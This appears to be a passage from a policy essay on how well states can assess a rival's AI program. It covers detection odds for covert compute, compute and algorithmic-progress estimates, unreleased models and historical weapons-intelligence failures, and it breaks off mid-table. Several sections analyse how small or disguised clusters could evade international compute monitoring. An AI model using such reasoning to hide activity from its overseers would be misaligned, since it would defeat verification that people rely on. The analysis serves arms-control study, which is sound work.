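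Suppose 1,000 countries each have a 10% chance of having a covert AI project, and a search detects 80% of such projects but raises a false alarm in 5% of countries without one. On average, 100 countries have a project, and the search finds 80 and misses 20. Of the 900 without one, 45 produce a false alarm and 855 produce nothing. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a covert project is 20 out of 875, or 2.3%. If it raises an alarm, the chance is 80 out of 125, or 64%. Finding nothing is quite reassuring under these assumptions, but a government that attacked a suspected site after every alarm would be wrong more than a third of the time.

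The starting estimate also matters a lot. An analyst who initially put the chance of a covert project at 1% should raise it to only 14% after the same alarm. One who started at 30% should still put it at 8% after a search that found nothing. Two honest agencies could therefore read the same satellite images and disagree about whether to worry.

Keeping the false alarm rate for a whole country to 5% requires a very low error rate for each site examined. If the search has to examine 1,000 lookalikes, roughly the number of data centers above 10 MW, the chance of wrongly flagging each one can be no more than 1 in 20,000. With 30,000 lookalikes, as there might be for a site of 1,000 H100e, the limit is about 1 in 600,000. Searching for smaller sites therefore makes both false alarms and misses more likely.

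Adding detection methods should help, and it helps a great deal if the methods fail independently. It helps far less if they share a blind spot, meaning a kind of project that none of them can detect. The table keeps the 10% starting estimate and the 5% false alarm rate for each method. In the rows with a blind spot, 15% of covert projects are invisible to every method, though each method alone still finds 80% of all covert projects.

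| Search | Chance of a covert project if every method finds nothing |
|---|---|
| One method that finds 20% of projects | 8.6% |
| One method that finds 80% | 2.3% |
| Two independent methods | 0.5% |
| Two methods with a shared blind spot | 1.8% |
| Six independent methods | 0.001% |
| Six methods with a shared blind spot | 2.2% |

With the blind spot, no alarms from six methods is hardly more reassuring than no alarm from one. It is slightly less reassuring than no alarms from two, because six methods raise more false alarms, so a country with nothing to hide is less likely to trigger none. The same problem affects alarms. If two independent methods both raise one, the chance of a covert project is 97%, but if both are reacting to the same bitcoin mine, it stays at 64%.

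Detection methods seem to share blind spots. Koopmanschap and Barten call satellite images and power records independent, so each can catch what the other misses. But by their own account both get worse as a site shrinks, and a site of 100 H100e looks ordinary in both. Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as "largely independent", yet whistleblower programs and interviews both fail if everyone who knows about the project is loyal and keeps quiet. Intelligence agencies that rely on recruiting insiders would have the same problem.

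Chip records can supplement overhead images because they don't depend on the size of the building. A reliable register would show that 100,000 chips were missing whether they were in one place or 1,000. A treaty could create such a register. Without a register, American analysts have to combine images that can miss small sites with estimates of China's chips that are uncertain by more than a million H100e. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing unilaterally. That would be useful even without a treaty, but the agencies would gain most from methods that work on sites too small to recognize from above.

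## How well do the visible signs predict a rival's real capability?

The case for observability depends most on its fourth premise, that an observer can infer how good a rival's models are from the visible signs. If American analysts could count every AI chip in China and find every data center, they would know how much computing China could do, but they would still have to work out how good its models were.

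### Why more compute has gone with more capability

With more training compute, a developer can train a larger model on more data, and both tend to improve the model. But the companies with the most chips also tend to have the newest methods, so it is hard to tell how much of an improvement comes from compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the effects of compute and methods in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

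They first put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 published scores. As in CAISI's method, a model's expected score depends on how far its capability, C, exceeds the test's difficulty. On this scale, the first GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65, and the best models gained about 0.55 a year.

The scale has some predictive value. Ho and colleagues compared it with a separate measure, the time humans need for the tasks a model can complete, and found a close fit (an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). The scale works less well for specialized abilities. Some Claude models did better than it predicted at programming and worse on a test that uses images. A good estimate of a rival's general level could therefore mislead a government worried about one military skill.

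The study related capability to compute with the equation C = k ln F + b, where C is capability, F is training compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods. It estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had used the same recipe within each family but different amounts of compute. The estimates averaged 0.168, which means that ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to a model's capability, or roughly eight months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. Compute is therefore a useful guide to capability when two developers have equally good methods.

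### How fast do methods improve?

Methods do not stay equal for long. Among the best models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing by k and taking the exponential gives e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so each year a developer needed about a sixth of the previous year's compute to reach the same capability. A result that took 10^26 operations would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later.

The estimates are very uncertain. The three Llama families give central estimates of fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold improvement a year, and the full range runs from no improvement to fiftyfold. Each family has only four models. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the highest estimate but found no strong reason to exclude it.

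Other studies disagree partly because they measure different things. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looked at the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, and contrasted its result with a 2024 paper's finding that initial training improved threefold per year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models, combining each year's published methods with each year's public data. From 2019 to 2025, better data made training 12 times as efficient and better model designs 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

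| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain | Compute to match a 10^26 run a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, initial training only | About 1.9× | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| The 2024 paper | Initial training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models | 6× (1–50×) | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best methods | 9× (3–40×) | 1.1 × 10^25 |
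| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 1.7–6.3 × 10^24 |

A rival that is behind may improve faster than the leaders, because it can copy their published methods and train on their models' answers. The higher estimates are therefore more relevant to a country that is catching up.

None of these rates can safely be projected over many years. At sixfold a year, after five years 10,000 H100e could match a 10^26 run in less than half an hour. One reason for doubt is that some methods work much better in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a new design saves about 10% at 10^20 operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. A method like that would do little for someone with a small cluster.

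Misjudging a rival's methods can mislead an analyst more than miscounting its chips. On the central figures, overestimating training compute threefold, an error satellites can help prevent, would make a model look about four months more advanced than it is. Misjudging the developer's methods by one year's progress would put the estimate off by six or seven months, and satellites can't help with that.

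### What Anthropic disclosed

On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave outsiders rare inside evidence. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He also wrote that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10^26 operations to train Grok 4 in 2025. An analyst who ranked models by training compute would therefore have put Grok 4 above most of the Claude models released a year later.

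Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's claim that it trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less than 10^26 operations, and the company benefits from looking efficient. But Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, acknowledged that publishing the figure would help competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish also supports lowering the compute threshold for regulation to 10^25 operations, and expects the change to cover more of Anthropic's models than of most other developers'. Because both positions could put Anthropic at a disadvantage, the claim is more credible than an ordinary boast, though it covers only "most" models and the largest may have used more.

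One outside estimate shows how such errors arise. Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, had guessed that Anthropic trained its Opus 4 models with about 3 × 10^26 operations. Nesov explained the reasoning in a thread on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). An outsider who knows a model's price can assume a profit margin and work back to the number of parameters the model uses for each token. Nesov's original figures were 650 billion parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which give about 3 × 10^26 operations under the 6ND rule.

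After Kaplan's post, Nesov revised the guesses to 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter, which gives about 7 × 10^25, a quarter of the original estimate. Both sets of guesses are plausible, and Nesov chose the second to fit Anthropic's statement, so the agreement doesn't confirm the statement. The fourfold difference comes entirely from quantities that Anthropic keeps secret.

If outsiders overestimate a model's compute, they will also give too little credit to its developer's methods. Suppose a study covering two years used correct compute estimates for the first models but estimates four times too high for the last. Its estimate of the yearly improvement in methods would be sixfold when the true rate was twelvefold. Ho and colleagues wrote before the 2026 models existed, so Kaplan's statement doesn't show that their data had this fault.

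Even inside the companies, training measurements predict capability only loosely. Developers can measure a model's pretraining loss, which is its error in predicting text after the first stage of training. They then use reinforcement learning to train it to solve problems and follow instructions. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Kaplan's post, compares loss with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss of 0.876 but scored 137, below o3.

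The relationship between loss and capability has also changed over time. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, METR estimated that OpenAI's loss fell four to ten times as fast in 2026 as it had from 2022 to 2025, while capability did not accelerate as much. A foreign government that stole the loss figures could have badly overestimated how much OpenAI's models were improving.

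A developer could also falsify its loss. In 机器之心's account, Kaplan argues that changes to the end of the first stage of training could make the loss look worse without harming the finished model. Customers don't pay for low loss, so the company would give up nothing. To get a worse score on a broad set of capability tests, it would have to sell a worse product or lie.

Developers guard their methods even when they give outsiders access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR had unusually good access and could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster, which is also the information a rival's analysts would need.

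### Could a small cluster train a frontier model?

Kaplan's figure makes covert training look easier. The largest cluster that outsiders could easily miss has roughly 10,000 H100e. If it ran at 40% of its chips' rated speed, as a well-run training job might, it would perform 10^26 operations in about 146 days with 8-bit numbers, or 292 days with 16-bit numbers. A state with Anthropic's methods could therefore complete such a run at a site that nobody had noticed. After another year of sixfold progress, the 8-bit run would take 24 days.

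backslashN, who started the LessWrong thread, called this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Plan A, for example, would make algorithmic advances public, on the theory that both governments would be watching every cluster large enough to use them. Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations and methods have since become three times as efficient, a covert project would still need 10^26 to match it, and more to match its successors. Those figures are also guesses.

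But the final training run is only a small part of a program's computing. Before it, a developer runs many experiments to find which methods work, generates training data with other models, and abandons runs that fail. Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that the final runs of its released models accounted for only a minority of this.

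Anthropic's spending suggests a similar split. At $2 to $3 an hour for each H100e, a 10^26 run would cost $70 million to $105 million in 8-bit arithmetic, or twice that in 16-bit. According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to serving customers, one such run would be only about 1% to 4% of the rest. Some of the remainder paid for other models, but experiments and data generation probably took much of it.

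The need to run experiments would slow a hidden project down. If experiments took ten times as much compute as the final training run, a cluster of 10,000 H100e would need more than four years to do both. The model would be badly out of date by then, unless the open projects had also slowed down. With 100,000 H100e, the project could finish in less than six months, but a cluster that size is much harder to hide.

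Total compute is a better guide to how fast a rival can advance the frontier than to whether it can reproduce last year's best model. A follower can read about methods that others have tested, hire people who know which experiments failed, or steal the code. It could then spend most of its compute on the final training run rather than on experiments. A state that stole a finished model's weights would need no training compute at all. Tracking total compute therefore protects much less against a covert project that is content to follow than against one that aims to lead.

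Visible signs may become a less reliable guide as AI does more of the research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Automated researchers still need chips for their experiments, but if they choose better experiments, a developer could improve its methods faster without building anything a satellite could photograph. Anthropic proposes that laboratories regularly report this percentage and how they allocate their compute, and it plans to let outside evaluators check its own figures.

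### Models that exist but are not on sale

Even perfect tests of every publicly available model would miss the models that developers don't release to the public. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave access only to selected organizations, so that they could secure their software before others had a model with the same hacking skills. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes the recipients as a few major technology companies. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had access, and its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* called the model a step up from earlier ones. A Chinese agency reading these accounts could not run the model to check them.

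Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) tried to establish as much as possible from public evidence. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of these benchmarks measure exploit development, or turning a known flaw into a working attack. This is strong evidence of a real advance in that skill, but nearly all of the evidence came from Anthropic and testers to whom it had given access.

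Some commentators argued that Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI found some support for this, because some published scores came from an early version that was close to GPT-5.5. Anthropic's partners had a much stronger version from April. A rival relying on the public scores could easily have tracked the weaker version.

Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. In April, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 large organizations was 2.4 times the 2025 level, and in May it was 3.6 times that level. An analyst could have noticed this jump without any announcement from Anthropic. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of the model, so the organizations may have found more flaws just because they searched harder. In curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor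 flaw and raised four false alarms. The curl project had reportedly already used several AI tools to search its code, and its lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos Preview was better than those tools.

Anthropic also had stronger models that it had not announced. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's charts include three internal models from August, September and November 2026, which scored 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 on the company's index. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model Anthropic had released by early December, scored 179.4, lower than the internal model from September.

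The November model's lead of 6.9 points over Fable 5.2 equals roughly three months of progress, since Anthropic's released Fable models gained 4.7 points in the two months from June to August. In Raschka's comparison, the best open model trailed the best public one by about the same amount of time, 93 days. A Chinese laboratory that measured itself only against American products might therefore underestimate the real gap by half, unless it had an equally strong unreleased model. Nobody outside Anthropic could have made this calculation before December 4.

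### Would a rival advertise its most useful abilities?

Developers have good reasons to publish impressive test scores, but those reasons are weaker for an ability that loses its value once the target knows about it. For example, an army will change its codes if it learns that the enemy can read its messages. Britain did not publicly reveal that it had read Germany's Enigma messages until almost three decades after the war.

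On December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed an ability of this kind. While testing unreleased models in the preceding months, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies said the findings are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newest American standards, which use different mathematics. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

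A foreign government could learn from Anthropic's and OpenAI's statements that their models can find encryption flaws, but not how strong that ability is. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the companies will not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, and that they did not name the affected algorithms. American agencies also described the danger differently. Three of them jointly found no immediate and widespread threat, while the National Security Agency, in a separate notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information".

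The companies' actions are better evidence than either description. Both moved up the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. That is expensive and disruptive, so they presumably think the weaknesses are serious.

Both cases partly contradict the idea that strategic abilities stay secret. Anthropic prominently announced Mythos Preview's hacking skills, and the cryptographic discoveries became public within months. American companies want their customers to fix vulnerable systems, and warning those customers can earn the companies a reputation for responsibility. But the examples are a biased sample, because outsiders cannot list abilities that have not been announced.

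A government that controlled the laboratory would have different priorities. If a Chinese model had found the same weaknesses first, Beijing could have quietly protected its own networks and read other countries' messages for as long as the secret lasted. Washington could have done the same if the two companies had worked only for the National Security Agency. The joint statement includes the warning that "American labs are not the only research labs". Two labs found weaknesses independently, which makes it more likely that a third could do so and say nothing.

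The abilities that matter most in a surprise attack are probably the hardest to observe, at least in a state program. An analyst can still treat strong general capability as a warning. A laboratory whose public models are excellent at mathematics and programming may well have models that can break codes, whether or not it says so. But an analyst can infer only a range of possible capabilities this way, and the high end will look alarming for almost any leading laboratory.

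### Why most forecasters expected too little

A rival also has to judge what is coming next, because a data center takes years to build, and public forecasts have a poor record. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd thinks a reader would have done well to assume that what they promised in six months would take six to 18.

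Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters but still underestimated it. He expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94% by September. These forecasters could see benchmark scores, papers and chip sales from the world's most closely watched AI companies. A government forecasting a more secretive rival would usually have less information.

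Some forecasts were too high. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from the AI Futures Project, predicted rapid progress towards superintelligence. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later data raised this to about 75%. So well-informed people with much the same public evidence erred in both directions, though Todd found that most erred on the low side.

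These failures do not show that outsiders misjudged the models available at the time, because someone can know exactly how today's model scores and still fail to predict a new method. Ho and colleagues give the example of a straight line fitted to the best models' capabilities up to September 2024. It would have slightly underestimated capabilities over the following year, because developers then began to release models trained to reason step by step.

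Observers might still notice an acceleration soon after it begins. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a statistical test detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months under realistic conditions. But it raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations where nothing had changed. If an analyst thought there was a 10% chance of an acceleration, an alarm would raise that chance to only 23%, even if the test never missed a real one. The test also depends on published scores, so if a laboratory sped up internally in January but released nothing until June, the two or three months would start in June.

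## Were warships and warheads easier to assess than AI?

Errors like these support the opacity thesis only if states judged older weapons more accurately. Governments often misjudged ships and missiles, which supporters of the thesis contrast with AI because a rival can count them. Historians can now check how well rivals knew four things at the time: how many weapons the other side had, how good they were, where they were, and how many more were coming.

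### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped each major naval power's total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers. It also banned new battleships that exceeded 35,000 tons or had guns larger than 16 inches. The London treaty of 1930 added limits on smaller warships. Neither treaty provided for inspections. The political scientists Vaynman and Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* that intelligence services could check compliance on their own because warships looked so different from merchant ships. Warships had heavy armor, large guns and advanced engines. Shipyards often built them to special designs but mass-produced cargo ships.

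A navy would therefore have struggled to hide an extra battleship, but it could fairly easily build a ship heavier than it admitted, because foreigners couldn't weigh it. Japan announced its Mogami-class cruisers would displace only 8,500 tons. On hearing the published figures, Britain's chief naval designer reportedly said the Japanese must be lying or building the ships out of cardboard. The British found out that the Italian cruiser Gorizia was over the 10,000-ton limit when it docked at Gibraltar for repairs in 1936.

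The best-known deception concerned Yamato, the largest battleship ever built. Building it broke no treaty, because Japan's obligations ended in December 1936 and the navy ordered the first two ships of the class in 1937. But Japanese designers had started work in 1934, while the treaties still applied, and prepared at least 23 designs, according to 19FortyFive's *Battleship Yamato Holds the Record for the Biggest ‘Guns’ Ever*. A foreigner watching the shipyards would have seen no sign of this design work.

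According to NavWeaps, a website about naval weapons, the American naval attaché in Tokyo reported in January 1938 that Japan was building two battleships of well over 35,000 tons and planned a third and possibly a fourth. That was the right number of ships. The British, French and German attachés estimated their size at 45,000 tons, and most observers expected 16-inch guns. The ships actually displaced more than 60,000 tons and had 18.1-inch guns. Japan called the guns "special type 40 cm", which is just under 16 inches, and the false name helped mislead the Americans when they intercepted it in 1943.

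In February 1944, American analysts worked out Yamato's true size from a photograph, but the ship designers they consulted objected that such a large vessel would be impractical. That August, almost seven years after construction began, a US Navy intelligence bulletin still listed Yamato at 40,000 tons. This was about a third too low and less accurate than the attachés' guesses from before the war.

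This mistake mattered less than its size suggests. American officers later calculated that Yamato's guns could fire 45,000 yards, about 7% farther than the 42,000 yards of their own 16-inch guns. The ship also kept the same guns for its whole life, so the correct figure was still useful when the officers got it.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957. In February 1959 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, said the country had organized mass production of ICBMs. The test was good evidence that the missile worked. Khrushchev's claim was only a signal in Jervis's sense, and it was false or at least greatly exaggerated. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap" that favored the Soviet Union.

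American intelligence agencies had very little evidence of how many Soviet missiles existed, as they admitted in August 1960 in *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, a secret estimate that the State Department has since published. They had no direct evidence of the production rate and could not positively identify a single operational launch site apart from the test range. So they reasoned from Soviet strategy and general manufacturing practices, and the military services reached very different answers. *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), a memo for a senior CIA official, lists what each agency had expected.

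| Estimate | Missiles ready to launch in 1961 | In mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960, Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| August 1960, CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960, Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961, main estimate | 50–100 | – |
| September 1961, main estimate | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961, Air Force dissent | About 50 | About 250 |

In 1961 the Soviet Union had deployed its first ICBM at only one operational location, according to Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history published by the CIA. Later accounts usually credit that site, Plesetsk, with four launchers. The missile gap in fact favored the United States, probably from as early as 1959. Bird and Bird point out that the Air Force, which made the highest estimates, stood to gain most from a large Soviet threat. But the Army's and Navy's estimates were also far too high, so self-interest explains only part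 of the error.

The CIA's first successful Corona satellite, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights had. Analysts needed this coverage to show that missiles were absent, which a plane photographing a narrow strip could not do. They could recognize launch sites in the field because these looked like the ones at the test range. By September 1961, they thought they had good coverage of more than half the areas where the Soviet Union was most likely to deploy ICBMs. A Soviet colonel, Oleg Penkovsky, had separately told the CIA that Khrushchev was bluffing.

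Forecasts improved too, because analysts could now count construction sites. In *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), another estimate published by the State Department, they based their high forecast on 25 existing launchers and 12 new complexes of eight launchers each, for a total of 121. Their low forecast assumed ten launchers and eight complexes, or 74 launchers in all. In late 1963, the Soviet Union had 105 to 120 operational launchers, according to an estimate in the State Department's records. The new forecast was about right, while the lowest forecast from 1960 was nearly twice that number and the Air Force's was about six times too high.

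Long-range missiles became so easy to count partly because of satellites and partly because they became easier to distinguish from space rockets. Vaynman and Volpe point out that in the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch facilities for its space program as for its missiles. The United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, but it wanted inspections to tell the two apart, and the Soviet Union refused. Over the next few years, space rockets grew larger and stayed at well-known launch centers, while missiles moved into underground silos in remote areas. By the arms talks of the 1970s, the Americans had stopped asking for inspections.

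### Warheads

The agreements of the 1970s limited launchers partly because satellites could detect silos but could not count warheads, which fit inside a truck or a bunker. Outsiders' estimates of warheads were therefore worse than their estimates of launchers. In 1993 the head of Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy, Viktor Mikhailov, said that the Soviet arsenal had peaked at 45,000 warheads in 1986. That was 12,000 more than most people had believed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arsenal Was Larger Than U.S. Thought*, so the usual estimate had been about 27% too low. Mikhailov also said Russia had more than 1,200 metric tons of bomb-grade uranium, over twice the common estimate.

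Mikhailov had a reason to exaggerate the amount of uranium, because the United States had agreed to buy 500 tons of it and was considering buying more. His warhead figure may also be somewhat high. The Carnegie Endowment (2005), a think tank, later put the peak at just over 40,700, which would make the usual figure about 19% too low. The American government seems to have underestimated the arsenal too. In December 1991, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney gave a "ballpark figure" of 25,000 to 30,000 Soviet warheads, according to the National Security Archive's *3429 Soviet Nuclear Warheads Outside Russia at End of USSR in 1991*. By Mikhailov's account, 32,000 still remained in May 1993, after years of reductions.

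Satellite photographs showed where many of the warheads were. Handler (1999), in *Russian Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Rates and Storage Site Capacity*, used old Corona images to study the storage sites, but still had to piece together the size of the arsenal from imprecise and contradictory statements. Satellite images can show a bunker but not how many warheads it holds, much as they can show a data center but not how many of its racks contain chips. Analysts still estimate the number of Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons indirectly. *Atomic Accounting*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, infers the number assigned to Russia's forces from how many military units can use them and what those units' tasks are.

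The uncounted warheads were less dangerous than they sound, because a warhead needs a missile or an aircraft to reach its target. Americans who knew the number of Soviet launchers therefore knew roughly how large a first attack could be, even if the estimate of the total stockpile was wrong by thousands of warheads.

### Biological weapons

The worst failure involved biological weapons, which left almost nothing to count. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing them, and then greatly expanded its program. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organization it set up in the 1970s and presented as a civilian maker of medicines and vaccines. The program employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

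Western governments had some warning. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found this plausible. American intelligence agencies did not, but they had no idea how large the Soviet biological weapons program was. They began to learn this only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain.

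The case is evidence against expecting insiders to expose a secret AI project quickly. MIRI's argument that a state could never rely on thousands of technicians to stay silent proved right, but only after about 15 years. Many of the staff probably knew only their own part of the work, and the Soviet Union made it very hard to leave or to talk to foreigners.

Satellites were little help because the same fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological agents (Daley, 2026, *Proving the Negative*). The convention had no inspection system and still has none. Daley blames this partly on the technology and partly on ordinary politics, such as disputes over commercial secrets and export controls.

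### Is AI more like a missile or a fermenter?

Vaynman and Volpe compare technologies on two dimensions. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether military and civilian versions develop separately, where and how owners deploy them, and how fast someone could convert one into the other. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and businesses use the technology.

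Silo missiles are easy to distinguish from civilian technology and have few uses, and the superpowers managed to limit them. Military uses of biotechnology are hard to distinguish from civilian ones, and the technology has spread throughout civilian industry, though biological weapons have a narrow military role. Vaynman and Volpe studied 24 technologies and found five, including cyber weapons and modern drones, that became both hard to distinguish and widely used. States reached an arms control agreement on only one of the five, biological weapons, and it had no verification measures. They expect AI to belong in this group, because the signs of military use would be hidden in software and AI is spreading through both armies and economies.

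Their evidence is about whether states can agree on arms control, not how well a rival can estimate strength. Integration surrounds a military project with civilian lookalikes, but it can also help an outside analyst because it brings shareholders, customers and competitors who demand information. Daley places the computing clusters used for frontier AI between missile silos and biotechnology, because they are large industrial installations but can run commercial and military work on the same chips.

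Katzke and Futerman accept Vaynman and Volpe's framework and agree that AI in general scores badly on it. They argue that a project to build superintelligence would be an exception, because it would need the largest data centers and would have no role in the economy until it succeeded.

Katzke and Futerman's claim looks weaker now than when they made it in December 2024. The largest data centers today are commercial, so a superintelligence project could look like any other AI company's site. The next model a company builds to sell could also be a step towards superintelligence. American intelligence had the same difficulty telling military from civilian nuclear work in 1963, when it called the early stages of a plutonium weapons program "scarcely distinguishable from a purely peaceful program". A company can also quickly move chips from serving customers to training without changing the building.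 And Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models makes it seem more likely that better methods will reduce the computing needed, which they conceded would weaken their case.

A superintelligence project might stand out only on the test of deployment. Rivals would notice if a government took over a huge data center and its customers lost their service, or if a leading laboratory stopped releasing models. Katzke and Futerman are therefore probably right about a separate government project with its own site and no customers, but probably wrong about one inside a company that keeps selling ordinary models. Even then, the project's size would narrow the search to perhaps a few dozen organizations, far fewer than the laboratories and breweries that own a fermenter.

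### How AI compares

The table rates how well rivals could answer each question. The ratings are rough judgments based on the evidence above, and the AI ratings draw on the earlier evidence about chips, data centers and models.

| Technology | Numbers | Quality | Location | Future growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships | Good | Poor for Yamato, whose size was a third too low in 1944 | Good while in the shipyard | Good, because ships took years to build |
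| ICBMs before satellites | Very poor | Fair, from watching tests | Very poor | Very poor, two to six times too high |
| ICBMs in silos | Good | Fair, from watching tests | Good | Fair, from construction sites |
| Soviet warheads | Fair, about a fifth to a quarter too low | Fair, from nuclear tests | Fair for storage sites, poor for what they held | Poor, because the uranium stock was unknown |
| Soviet biological weapons | Very poor | Very poor | Poor, because sites looked civilian | Very poor |
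| AI | Good for American companies' chips, poor for China's | Good for released models, poor for secret ones | Good for large data centers, poor for small ones | Fair for data centers, poor for capabilities |

On this record, AI is easier to judge than missiles were before satellites, and much easier than Soviet biological weapons, but harder than missiles in silos. The opacity thesis is therefore right about the weapons its supporters usually have in mind, but those weapons were unusually easy to count, and became so only after years of expensive mistakes.

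The biggest advantage in assessing AI is public evidence of quality. Outsiders can test a released AI model within days and look up its results on leaderboards, whereas no American could buy a Soviet missile and test it. Commercial records also help. An analyst today can read Nvidia's sales figures every quarter, but in 1960 the CIA had no accounts from the factories that made Soviet missiles. Both advantages would shrink if governments took over the leading laboratories, and commercial records are already much less helpful for assessing Chinese chips.

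AI is harder to assess in one respect, because its quality can change within months. The US Navy could have learned the size of Yamato's guns years late and still found the answer useful. The July 2026 tests of Moonshot's hacking skills were badly out of date by October.

Unlike the older weapons, an AI model can be stolen by copying it. A spy who stole the plans for a missile still needed a factory to build it, which might be visible, whereas a model's weights are the finished product. The owner may not notice the theft, because the original stays where it was. The thief does need chips to run the copy, just as a warhead needs a launcher, so counting a rival's chips gives an upper limit on how many copies it can run at once. But a single copy, even of a model as large as Kimi K3, needs so few chips that no satellite could pick out the building that contained them.

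## Who sees whom, and does a better view of a rival calm a race?

How well a state can judge a rival's AI also depends on which state is judging. American and Chinese officials have different evidence about each other's AI, and both have some that the public never sees.

### What each government can see

The US government can see furthest into American laboratories. An executive order of June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July 1, so a developer might hesitate to refuse access. This access shows officials where the American frontier is but gives them no direct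 information about China.

American officials can assess China's AI by testing its downloadable models, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. They also see companies' applications for licenses to export restricted chips, though these don't cover smuggled chips. Their satellites presumably take sharper pictures than commercial ones do.

Chinese officials can read American companies' securities filings, building permits, court records and staff profiles. Epoch AI's database of data centers covers mostly American sites, so it is probably more useful in Beijing than in Washington. AI Frontiers argues that spying is easier for China overall, because security at American laboratories is lax and China's government faces far fewer legal limits when it hunts for spies at home.

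These ratings are rough judgments of how well each observer can answer five questions.

| Question | Public | US government | Chinese government |
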